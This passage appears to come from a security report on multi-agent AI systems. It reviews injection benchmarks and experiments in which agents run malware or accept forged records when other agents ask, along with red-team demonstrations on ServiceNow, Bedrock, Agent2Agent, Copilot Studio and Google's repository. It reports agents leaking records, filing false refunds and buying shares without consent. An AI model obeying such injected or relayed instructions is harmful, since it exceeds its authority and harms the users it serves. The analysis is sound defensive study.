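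According to The Decoder, the attack success rate after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test also fell for Anthropic's models, from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. The previous best result was 2.6%, for Mythos 5. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

These percentages look alike but count different things, and the conditions vary as well.

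| Model | Test | Reported success rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection test | 2.0% | Success within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents | 0% | Success in any of 129 scenarios |
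| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% | Success by the 200th attempt |

GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% and Opus 5's 2.0%, for example, don't show that the two models are about equally resistant, because an attacker gets one try in OpenAI's measure and 15 in Gray Swan's, and the attacks differ. Even the browser result, no successes in 129 scenarios, would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks such an agent might face.

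The last row of the table shows how much repeated attempts can matter. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt when the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards. Safeguards reduced that to 57.1%, a real improvement but still a serious risk for a firm whose payment agent an attacker can approach 200 times. Newer models may do much better under the same conditions, but a success rate after 15 attempts does not show how well they would resist 200.

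OpenAI's tests also show that indirect attacks succeed far more often than direct ones. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find such weaknesses. Indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often. For GPT-6 Sol, the figures in Cross imply failure rates of 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones, a ratio of nearly 300. These ratios are only a rough guide because the two kinds of attack may not be equally difficult. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an orchestrator that reads invoices.

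If a firm received 1,000 hostile invoices that were as effective as OpenAI's indirect attacks, about 29 would succeed at a rate of 2.87%. But the test did not measure how many hostile invoices a firm receives or how closely they resemble OpenAI's attacks. TechRepublic similarly notes that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

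A firm also cannot treat the failure rate for one model as the rate for a system of agents, because Triedman and colleagues' attacks succeeded even with agents that resisted ordinary injection on their own. It also cannot assume that a system built with Opus 5 or GPT-6 Sol fails as often as one built with GPT-4o, because a model that is better at recognizing hostile text may also be better at recognizing a false status report. Rerunning the older experiment with current models would test this directly.

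In the system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says its work on agent safety covers malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations, and resistance to prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of Anthropic's November card, also lists a section on prompt injection in agentic systems. None of these published descriptions of developers' tests mentions an orchestrator that directs subordinate agents that can make payments.

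OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes somewhat closer, with headings on prompt injection, whether the model respects automatic review, and how it engages with messages from external agents. The last two appear under alignment, separately from the injection tests, and none of the headings refers to payments or to orders from an orchestrator. An external agent also lacks the authority that makes an orchestrator's order persuasive, so a model could learn to ignore external agents and still pay when its own orchestrator passes on a false approval.

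## Experiments on whether agents obey and believe one another

In version A of the invoice example, the payment agent receives an instruction to pay $40,000 and a statement that the invoice is approved. To make the payment, it has to obey the instruction and believe the statement, in the sense of acting as if it were true. Obeying and believing are separate weaknesses. An agent might ignore a stranger's instructions but believe the stranger's claims, or it might follow an instruction without relying on any claim.

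The results of experiments on the two weaknesses seem to conflict. In one experiment, all 18 models ran malware when another agent asked them to. In another, leading models resisted injected instructions in every place the researchers tried, but often gave wrong answers because a cheaper agent had believed a forged file.

### Obeying another agent's request

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would install malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The agents could run commands on the machine and had standing instructions to work securely. The malicious command arrived in a direct request, in a document the agent retrieved while answering a harmless question, or in a request from another agent.

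The paper's first version covered 17 models. The current version covers 18, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| How the command arrived | Models that failed, first version | Models that failed, current version | Combinations of model and prompt that succeeded, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Poisoned document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 63 of 108 (58%) |
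| Request from another agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 89 of 108 (82%) |

In the current version, one model, Meta's Llama 4, accounts for the difference between 94.4% and 100%. It resisted every direct request but ran the malware when another agent asked it to.

The definition of failure raises these percentages. The researchers wrote six malicious prompts, tried all six on every model by every route, and counted the model as failing if any of them worked. A model with an independent 25% chance of obeying each prompt would fail 82% of the time. The last column of the table counts individual prompts instead, and the gap between direct requests and requests from another agent in that column is about eight percentage points.

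The choice of prompts also seems to explain why the two versions differ so much. The first version used a single command, which the current version reuses in two of its six prompts. One of those two, the least effective of the six, also has much the same accompanying message as before. On that prompt alone, 9 of the 18 models failed through direct requests, 9 through documents and 15 through another agent, close to the first version's 7, 9 and 14. With a weak prompt, having another agent make the request therefore compromises six or seven more models than a direct request does. Nearly every model fails even without another agent when there are six prompts to choose from, so using one compromises few more.

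(The first version's text also gives rates of 46.2, 69.2 and 84.6%, which contradict its own tables. They would fit 6, 9 and 11 models out of 13, so they may be left over from a smaller set of tests.)

The models that best resisted direct prompts changed the most when the prompts came through another agent. Claude Opus 4 obeyed two of the six prompts when they came directly and five when they came through another agent. Claude Sonnet 4 went from one to four, and Llama 4 went from none to four. But five of the 18 models obeyed fewer prompts from another agent than they did directly, and several others obeyed the same number.

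It is hard to tell how much of this is due to trust in the sender, because other things changed too. The direct requests and documents surrounded the command with pushy text that a model might recognize as an attack, while the second agent received only the command. The second agent's standing instructions also told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations. The paper calls the sender a peer, but these instructions made the second agent a subordinate. The experiment is therefore better evidence about orders from an orchestrator, like the one in version A, than the word "peer" suggests.

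Lupinacci and colleagues also replaced the general-purpose command tool with one that could only check whether another computer responds. Direct requests and poisoned documents still worked on the three models they tried, but requests from another agent failed because the receiving model kept only the address it needed. When they switched to a file-search tool with more powerful options, the attack through another agent worked on all three models again.

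A payment tool is also narrow, since it may accept only a payee and an amount. That restriction would keep out malware but not fraudulent payments, which need only those two inputs.

### Believing a weaker agent's report

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested belief by asking agents about fictional events, such as which of two characters had designed a treaty. The genuine record was in a store of files, where the researchers had also planted a forged record supporting the wrong character. Most forgeries contained two clues: they had an earlier date than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. An agent failed if it answered correctly without the forgery but gave the attacker's answer with it.

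The researchers used two commercial coding agents. In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the orchestrator and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 was its subagent. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol directed GPT-5.6 Terra. The orchestrator either searched the files itself or had to delegate the search. The table gives the number of wrong answers to 180 questions, and a dash means the researchers did not run the test.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Cheaper model alone | Orchestrator delegating to cheaper model | Orchestrator delegating to equal model |
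|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, claim repeated in several files | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Codex, several forgeries combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

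Delegation raised Claude Code's error rate from under 1% to 42% with the combined forgeries. Delegation alone did not cause the increase. Errors stayed at zero or one when the subagent was as strong as the orchestrator, and delegating a search of files with no forgery produced no errors in either product. Wang and Mannby found the same pattern in their own test software, where orchestrators failed 553 of 900 times with weaker subagents and 11 of 540 times with equally strong ones.

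The abstract reports almost no errors in over 1,000 trials of strong orchestrators searching alone, and the paper's count is two in 1,080, but those trials cover only the forgeries that the orchestrators were good at catching. Across all rows of the results where the forgery had the two clues, orchestrators working alone gave the wrong answer 331 times in 1,980, or about 17%. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the correction notice on 172 of 180 questions with no weaker model involved. Wang and Mannby recognize this limit and confine their claim to forgeries that a careful reader catches and a careless one misses.

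When the clues that it was forged were removed from the correction notice, Opus 5 accepted it 175 times and Sol accepted it all 180 times. This is hardly a defect, since organizations do correct their records and nothing in the file showed that the notice was forged.

The paper's title also slightly overstates its results. Against the combined forgeries, Haiku 4.5 failed on 136 questions when working alone, while the system that relied on it failed on 75. The system was therefore safer than its weakest agent, though far less safe than its strongest. It also often failed on different questions from Haiku. With the archivist's note, it failed on only five of the 22 questions that Haiku had got wrong alone, and on 15 that Haiku had got right. A firm that tested the cheaper model could estimate roughly how often the system would fail, but not on which questions.

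### What gets lost in the summary

Claude Code records subagents' reports, so Wang and Mannby could see where the warning signs disappeared. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgeries itself, it pointed out the missing reference line in all 180 runs. Only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports mentioned the problem. Opus gave the wrong answer after 21 of those 96 reports (22%) and after 54 of the 84 that left the problem out (64%).

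The missing warning appears to have mattered, but Opus also ignored some warnings it received. The comparison can't prove that the omissions caused the errors, because Haiku may have left out the warning on questions that were harder anyway. With the archivist's note, the researchers found no reliable link between omissions and errors.

They suspect that delegation also takes away the orchestrator's chance to check claims. Opus averaged 6.3 turns using tools when it searched for itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The attack did not work in a code repository, where one quick search could verify a claim. They present this as a hypothesis because delegating changes both what the orchestrator sees and how many steps it takes.

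In a separate simulation, an attacker deceived one agent, which then wrote a report for a second agent that had no access to the original files or any other source. Five models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, played the second agent and repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. When given the original record, they made no errors in 780 trials. An agent with nothing to check a report against can hardly do anything but repeat it, so the 751 cases are weak evidence about the models' judgement, but the payment agent in version A also has nothing to check a report against.

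The main limitation of these experiments for a payment system is that a wrong answer about a fictional treaty has no consequences, and a model might check more carefully before sending $40,000. The rates are also noisy. When Wang and Mannby tested the same question twice under the same conditions, the two results disagreed 13% of the time.

### Whether agents trust peers more than users

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply looser rules to other agents than to people. A proper test of this would use the same message and change only whether it comes from an agent or a person.

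In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) put identical malicious instructions either in the user's message or in text belonging to a tool. They tested 98 cases on ten open-weight models, with the same tools available in both conditions. Seven models obeyed clearly more often when the instruction came from the user. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, complied in 79% of cases when the instruction came from the user and 40% when it came through a tool. Two models showed no clear difference, and one obeyed more often when the instruction came through a tool.

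These experiments did not test messages from other agents, but the results suggest that whether such messages work depends on where the text appears in the model's context. Among models that their developers had trained for use as agents, an instruction succeeded 53.3% of the time when it was in a tool's description and 6.7% when it was in the tool's output. An orchestrator's instruction to a Claude Code subagent takes the place of the user's message, so the subagent may obey it without trusting agents more than people.

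*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) is the closest test of whether agents believe one another. It asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them how others had supposedly answered, describing the others as human experts, friends or language models. On reading comprehension, when all nine advisers were wrong, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time if the advisers were described as experts and 16.0% if they were described as other models. Without advice, the models were wrong on 10 to 12% of these questions, so the influence of answers attributed to other models was small. Answers attributed to friends had about as much influence.

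On the same questions, an expert and a language model gave the model under test opposite answers. When the tested model changed its answer, it moved toward the expert 91% of the time. When a friend replaced the expert, it moved toward the friend only 40% of the time. These models respond to claims of expertise, which an attacker can make up, rather than ranking people above machines or machines above people.

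Wang and Mannby's results are also evidence against the idea that models generally trust their peers. In their tests, models accepted a false report in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as the result of a subagent's work, but in 18 of 39 when the same report arrived as a message from a peer. In a comparison of 18 models, Opus 5 never changed a correct answer because a peer merely asserted the opposite, but did so 91% of the time when it saw a forged document. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, changed its correct answers 51% of the time after a peer's assertion and 8% of the time after a forged document. The models that best resisted peers tended to be the most easily misled by documents.

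Agents also obey people who have no authority over them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of the requests, disclosing 124 email records, and refused only those that looked openly suspicious. So when an agent obeys another agent, it may be because it obeys most requests, whoever makes them.

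*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that, over 1,488 chains of interaction, agents disclosed more information than they should as researchers raised the level of trust between them.

In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (October 2026), Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues gave an orchestrator subordinates that held a secret key or could read files, and asked the orchestrator for things it should have refused. They ran most trials only five times, with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so the results add little evidence for or against the idea that agents obey and believe one another.

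| Request to the orchestrator | Successes in five runs |
|---|---|
| Reveal the secret key | 0 |
| The same request, repeated up to 15 times | 3 |
| Read a sensitive configuration file | 2 |
| The same request, with an assurance that the file was harmless | 5 |

In three other trials, the user asked for the computer's account files, and the attack succeeded in one of 15 runs. Five runs with no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 52%, and five runs that all succeeded would be compatible with a rate as low as 48%. Even the difference between two successes and five could easily be chance. Because the hostile requests came from the user, these trials test whether an orchestrator passes on a bad request, not whether its subordinates trust it more than they would trust a person.

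The researchers ran each test of a group chat between agents three to five times. An agent let its secret slip in only one case, and the other two agents did not repeat it.

The evidence suggests that an agent set up to serve another agent will obey it at least as readily as it would a user, and that some models comply with requests from another agent that they would otherwise refuse. It doesn't support a general rule that agents trust other agents more than users.

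### How a subordinate's label affects the orchestrator

An orchestrator also has to decide which subordinate to ask and whose answer to use. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* tests this with the TrustFork benchmark, which turns 30 risky situations into 1,890 tasks. In each task, an orchestrator directs four subagents, one of which has a harmful goal. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so harm can occur only through a subagent it has authorized.

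Each subagent may have a label that gives its model, its tier (top-level or cheaper) or whether it comes from the same model family as the orchestrator. In some tasks, the label is false. The researchers ran the tasks on 16 systems, each pairing an orchestrating model with one of three agent programs, and obtained 27,826 valid runs.

The family labels had far more influence on which subagent the orchestrator consulted at the start of a task than on what the system finally did. In the eight systems built on the OpenCode program, orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were true and 74.6% when they were reversed. But the share of tasks in which that response determined what the system did rose only from 18.1% to 25.3%.

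Some of the increase may come from the set of models behind the subagents rather than from the label, because both change together in the paper's worked examples.

In TrustFork, when a second subagent contradicted the risky response, orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems. This percentage covers only runs where a contradiction appeared. The paper counts 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after being contradicted, or 2.7% of all valid runs. A language model scored the runs, and it agreed well, but not perfectly, with human experts on a sample of 96.

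Consulting more subagents had limited benefit. When the orchestrator consulted all four and at least one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

The researchers then gave one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, proof that its subagents' labels were genuine. The average severity of harm rose in all three agent programs, though only by a tiny amount in one. Proof of identity made the labels more persuasive but did not improve the subagents' advice. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, but the severity of harm still rose slightly in two of the three programs.

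Qiao and colleagues found that an agent's description of itself can have a similar effect. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini Pro to choose an agent for each of 106 flight-booking tasks. The candidates included copies of the same agent with different descriptions. The models picked the more positive description about 98% of the time, and the shorter of two equivalent names 96.7% of the time. An attacker who can list an agent among the candidates can therefore attract work without injecting any instructions.

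Both experiments concern how subordinates appear to an orchestrator, and neither changed how the orchestrator appeared to them, which is what matters when a payment agent receives a false approval.

### How 100% and almost 0% can both be right

Lupinacci and colleagues found that 100% of the models they tested obeyed at least one of six prompts from another agent. Opus 5 believed a forgery it had read for itself on one of 180 questions. These results are compatible, because the same model could obey one of the six prompts and still rarely believe a forgery.

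The comparison is harder with the explicit instructions that Wang and Mannby planted in some of their files, because that test also concerns obedience. The agents resisted these instructions everywhere the researchers tried them, although the paper's table of results has no row for this test. The difference in sender probably matters, because a line in a file that gives orders to any machine reading it looks more like an attack than a request from the agent that assigns the work. Lupinacci and colleagues also tested models from 2024 and 2025, while Wang and Mannby's coding agents ran on newer ones, so some of the resistance may come from better training.

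A payment agent could therefore ignore every command hidden in an invoice and still pay whenever its orchestrator told it to. Its measured compliance would be near 0% for the hidden commands and near 100% for the orchestrator's.

Whether a piece of text works as an instruction or a fact also depends on the task. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email asking for project details. If the user wants a reply to the email, its request becomes something for the agent to act on, although the text hasn't changed. Likewise, if a firm tells its orchestrator to pay all approved invoices, a forged note that an invoice is approved will trigger a payment even though the note contains no instruction.

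Defenses that look for commands can miss such a note. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes attacks that plant false information in an agent's long-term memory. Most of the agents in that study almost never followed ordinary injected instructions, though one design followed them 92% of the time. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to screen the planted text for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the entries that gave orders but only 6% of those that merely described something.

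A low injection success rate is weak evidence that a model will detect a forged approval. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than 96% of OpenAI's indirect injections, but in Wang and Mannby's test it accepted a forged correction notice on 172 of 180 questions (96%), even though the genuine record was in the same set of files.

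## Researchers' demonstrations on commercial agent platforms

Security companies have also attacked groups of agents on commercial platforms. In one demonstration, a help-desk ticket led an agent to expose a confidential record. In another, a chatbot user got an agent to file a false refund request, and in a third, a financial assistant bought shares its user had not asked for. These cases involve the permissions and default settings of real products, which most experiments leave out, but the researchers didn't count how often their attacks failed.

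### ServiceNow: an ordinary user's ticket and an administrator's rights

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Agents in its Now Assist product can call one another even if nobody has linked them in a workflow. One component manages the task and delegates parts of it, and another, the Orchestrator, finds a suitable agent for each part.

Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorized help-desk tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello also created an ordinary user account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket containing hostile text.

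When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, the text led it to enlist the second. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outsider.

Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator. The ordinary user chose the record and the administrator unknowingly supplied the authority to read it, so the agents were confused deputies, like Hardy's compiler. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that each component checks access against the identity that the previous component ran under. An administrator's identity can therefore pass down a chain of agents without any record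 of who wrote the text they are acting on.

ServiceNow also lets customers limit which of a user's roles an agent can use. This could stop an agent from granting administrator rights during a ticket-sorting task. It might not have protected the restricted ticket, because an agent that manages records needs permission to read them.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout Costello's tests. Three default settings helped the attack: the underlying model supported discovery of other agents, agents in the same channel joined the same team, and newly published agents were visible to their teammates. But AppOmni says the attacks worked only when tools could run without supervision. ServiceNow offers a supervised mode, in which a person must approve a tool's sensitive actions.

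It is less clear whether the defaults also removed that supervision. A setting that can force all of an agent's tools to run autonomously is off by default. ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* also requires a setup step before customers run those agents autonomously. So the defaults let the agents find each other but may not have allowed the whole attack.

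ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks. Costello told The Hacker News in November 2025 that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI".

Costello also found a separate flaw, BodySnatcher. *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* (Willing, 2026) describes it as a route to account takeover. ServiceNow patched it and, according to CyberScoop, had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the fix. Customers can install a patch for a flaw, but when a vendor considers the behavior intended, each customer has to find and change the relevant settings. ServiceNow has since tightened some of its defaults. Its *Now Assist AI agents release notes* list rules that deny access by default for new types of agent permission, although they don't connect the change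 to AppOmni's findings.

### Amazon Bedrock: a refund ticket but no refund

Amazon Bedrock is a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for building applications on AI models. In 2026, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a Bedrock application in which a supervisor agent directed three subordinate agents. The application was an AWS teaching example for managing energy use, and the researchers ran it in their own accounts.

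Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* assumes that the attacker is a legitimate user of the application's chatbot, so the hostile text came directly from the user rather than from a document that an agent read for someone else. The researchers first got agents to describe their own instructions and tools. They then got the supervisor agent to pass an instruction to the subordinate responsible for solar panels, which could create support tickets. The subordinate filed a ticket that falsely reported a hardware failure and requested a refund.

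Unit 42 says the ticket "issues a refund", but its evidence shows only the ticket. In the screenshots, the request is for 20,000 but the agent's response says 10,000. If an employee reads the ticket and decides whether to pay, the attacker has achieved little more than a customer who phones in a false complaint. If another agent pays refunds based on internal tickets, it is in the same position as the payment agent in version A of the invoice example, but Unit 42 describes no such agent.

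The attacks also depended on two protections being off: Bedrock's guardrail, which screens text for prompt attacks, and a pre-processing stage that classifies requests before they reach the agents. All the agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with AWS's standard prompt templates.

AWS responded by suggesting the guardrail, and Unit 42 confirmed that it stopped every attack in the demonstration. Unit 42 also reported no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. It doesn't describe trying to adapt the attacks to the guardrail, so the result shows only that the guardrail works against text written for an unprotected system. Even a perfect filter of this kind would not be a review gate, because nobody has to approve the ticket.

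Since the test, AWS has renamed the product Bedrock Agents Classic. It closed the product to new customers on July 30, 2026, and directed existing ones to a replacement called AgentCore. AWS's *New Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Capabilities Power the Next Wave of Agentic AI* says the replacement can block unauthorized actions with fixed rules that run outside the agent's code. This is close to version B of the invoice example, in which the payment service enforces the rule. However, the announcement only describes a product feature, and customers still have to write rules that cover the right actions.

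### Agent2Agent: the consulted agent takes control

Agent2Agent is an open standard that lets agents exchange messages and delegate tasks, including between companies. In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated an attack between two agents that used the standard. According to eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, the researchers built the demonstration with Google's Agent Development Kit.

A financial assistant could see the user's portfolio and buy shares. When the user asked for news about the AI market, it consulted a research assistant that the researchers had made malicious. The research assistant supplied the news but also sent instructions during the exchange, and the financial assistant bought ten shares without the user's knowledge or consent.

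Here the consulted agent manipulated the agent that had called it. The financial assistant was the orchestrator and already had the power to trade, so training subordinates to question their orchestrators would have made no difference, though it might help the payment agent in version A.

Agent2Agent lets both agents remember their conversation, so a malicious agent can adapt over several messages instead of relying on one piece of planted text. In a separate demonstration, the research assistant asked follow-up questions that led the financial assistant to reveal its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. For the share purchase, the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew about the assistant's tools from that kind of leak or from public information.

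The researchers could watch this because they used a developer interface that displays every internal step. Unit 42 expects that an ordinary chatbot would show the user only the final news summary. A user might then learn of the purchase from an account statement.

Unit 42 found no vulnerability in the protocol and had not seen the attack in real use. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. But it calls the attack easy to carry out, because an attacker needs only to get the victim's agent to connect to a malicious one. That is harder when a firm approves each outside agent by hand than when its orchestrator picks from an open list, especially since Qiao and colleagues found that models strongly prefer agents that describe themselves in flattering terms.

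The user never had to confirm a trade in the demonstration, and Unit 42's main recommendation is to seek approval through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. Unit 42 reports no reply from the protocol's maintainers. The closest thing to a response from Google is general guidance for users of its toolkit. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (August 2026) warned that traditional perimeter security cannot detect how an agent behaves internally. To test defenses, they built a customer-support agent that can issue refunds.

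### Direction of influence and review gates

| Platform | Direction of influence | Power behind the action | Review gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | From a ticket-reading agent to a more powerful agent | An administrator's rights, used by the second agent | Available, but not on for the tools involved |
| Bedrock | From a supervisor to its subordinate | A ticket tool held by the subordinate | None described |
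| Agent2Agent | From a consulted agent to its caller | A share-buying tool held by the caller | None described |

In the Bedrock case, the influence runs in the same direction as in the invoice example, but the outcome is the mildest of the three. The Agent2Agent case comes closest to an unauthorized payment, but the influence runs in the opposite direction. In the ServiceNow case, an agent with little power got help from one with more, as in version A, although the ticket-reading agent was not the other's regular supervisor.

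None of the three attacks got past a working approval step. They are evidence of what agents do when no person has to approve an action. The ServiceNow result suggests that supervision would have given the administrator a chance to stop the copying, but the administrator might not have noticed anything wrong, because a request to update a ticket looks routine.

### Later cases at Microsoft and Google

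Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, has a feature called Connected Agents that lets one agent use another's tools. Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* describes a customer-support agent that could send email from a company's official address using the agent owner's credentials. Someone with access to the same environment, such as a disgruntled employee about to leave, could connect a second agent to it and use it to send messages in the company's name.

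This attack didn't need prompt injection, because connected agents were allowed to ask the support agent to do what it did. The platform turned the connection feature on by default for new agents. The calling agent's log recorded the call, but the support agent's activity log did not, so an investigator who started with the support agent, which sent the emails, would have found no trace of the request.

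Zenity Labs does not report a response from Microsoft. In February, Microsoft (2026) published a list of risky Copilot Studio settings, including agents shared with a whole organization and agents that don't require users to log in. Microsoft recommends limiting sharing and requiring authentication, which is on by default. Authentication alone would not stop the departing employee, who has a valid login. Zenity advises against letting sensitive tools run on the owner's credentials.

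A case at Google is more informative about authorization because it involved a restriction that was switched on. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) examined the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit on behalf of the security company Pillar Security. Outsiders can propose changes, and Google's maintainers decide which to accept. One agent sorted the proposals. A second agent had more power, and only trusted people were supposed to be able to start it.

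The sorting agent posted its comments through an account that had trusted status. If hostile text in a proposal led it to call on the second agent, the system allowed the request because it came from a trusted account. The restriction worked as written, but it checked which account made the request, not whether a trusted person wanted the action. Surapani and colleagues' distinction between authentication and authorization describes the same gap.

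An attacker who got that far could obtain a credential for editing other people's comments and submitting reviews. Lisichkin showed that the attacker could use it to fabricate a history in which a trusted person had requested an automated review and the reviewer had approved the change. A maintainer still had to accept the change by hand, but the attacker could falsify the evidence on which the maintainer would rely.

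Google declined to pay a reward for the report because the attack required a maintainer to act and because it doesn't reward reports of attacks that depend on deceiving people. It still hardened the repository and credited the finding. Pillar considers the fabricated approval a serious risk, while Google considers the maintainer's decision an effective barrier. Both views depend on how carefully maintainers check a change that already appears to have passed review.

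Shortly after Lisichkin's first discovery, Google added another pair of agents with a similar weakness. One agent analyzed problems that outsiders reported, and the other wrote code to fix them when a trusted person asked. Hostile text could get the analysis agent to make that request, and the coding agent ran alongside long-lived credentials. Lisichkin could not establish whether those credentials allowed changes to the main code. Google said a further internal review step reduced the impact, and it confirmed a fix in July 2026.

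Lisichkin calls the first finding the earliest practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The faulty setup was in production, and another researcher had already made the real sorting agent post injected text. But Lisichkin tested the step from one agent to the other in a replica of the repository, so the evidence supports the claim that the live system was vulnerable, but not that one agent exploited another there.

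### What a proof of concept can show

One success proves that an attack is possible under the conditions of the test, which is enough to refute a claim that a safeguard always works. Costello's hostile ticket succeeded with ServiceNow's injection protection on, which shows that the protection can fail. Blocked attacks are weaker evidence that a safeguard works. Bedrock's guardrail stopped every attack Unit 42 had prepared, but an attacker expecting the guardrail would prepare different attacks.

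Measuring an attack's success rate requires counting failures, which a researcher who wants a working demonstration has little reason to do. Lisichkin reports that the model ignored the hostile text at first and complied after he revised the approach. With enough attempts, even an attack that rarely works will probably succeed once, and the published demonstration would look the same as one for an attack that always works. If a researcher committed in advance to a single attempt and published the result either way, a success would at least make a true success rate below 5% unlikely. None of these researchers describes making such a commitment.

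The results of the Cornell Tech and Yale test of spending caps, which PYMNTS reported, are counted out of the number of models tested, not the number of attempts. They are still better evidence of how widespread a weakness is than one success on one system.

Demonstrations also don't show how many customers are exposed. Costello told The Hacker News that organizations that don't examine their configurations closely are "likely already at risk". Neither that article nor AppOmni's says how many customers let privileged tools run unsupervised. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, classes AppOmni's work as risk research, not an incident report. It found no third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents.

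News coverage can present a demonstration as a real attack. Digital Watch's *Hackers abuse new AI agent connections* says that hackers are exploiting the Copilot Studio feature and attributes the finding to Zenity Labs, but Zenity's article describes a proof of concept that its own researchers built, with a hypothetical attacker. A count of incidents based on headlines would therefore include an attack that Zenity didn't report.

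### Who gains from the findings

The researchers' employers sell defenses against the attacks the researchers describe. On November 19, 2025, AppOmni (2025) announced a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents. The press covered Costello's findings that same month, and AppOmni's article on the attack recommends the product several times. Both Unit 42 articles promote Palo Alto Networks' security products, and Zenity's article suggests the company's own software for seeing the connections that Copilot Studio hides.

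Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports because so many are overhyped, but finds an earlier Zenity demonstration sobering. In that demonstration, an email to a replica of a customer-service agent caused the replica to send customer data back to the attacker. A commercial motive is a reason to doubt claims about how common or severe a problem is, but not a reason to doubt that a working demonstration worked.

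*Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* ("Your AI agent may send money to the wrong place"; Antipov, 2026) covers Ariel University research on three systems for agents that trade or pay: CoralOS, Fetch.ai's uAgents and the payment protocol AP2. According to the article, agents fail to check whom they are dealing with because of how the protocols are designed, not because of a software bug. The failures at ServiceNow and Google were different, because their systems had identified the account making the request and still allowed the wrong action.

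The platform vendors have interests too, since "intended behavior" and "the customer left the guardrail off" both shift responsibility away from them. The most reliable findings are therefore those that both sides accept. ServiceNow agrees that its agents can recruit one another as Costello described, AWS and Unit 42 agree that the attacks worked without the guardrail and failed with it, and Google changed its repository after Lisichkin's reports. The two sides disagree mostly about severity, for which neither has published any rates.

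## Losses and attempts reported from live systems

No customer lost money in the demonstrations on commercial platforms. On May 4, 2026, a public message on X led one AI system to instruct another to transfer cryptocurrency worth between $150,000 and $200,000. Among publicly reported losses, this is the clearest case of one agent's output being treated as authorization by another.

### How a chatbot came to control a wallet

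Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to people who mention it on X. Bankrbot, made by Bankr, trades cryptocurrency for X users who send it instructions in ordinary language. When an account first interacts with Bankrbot, the system automatically creates a wallet to hold that account's cryptocurrency.

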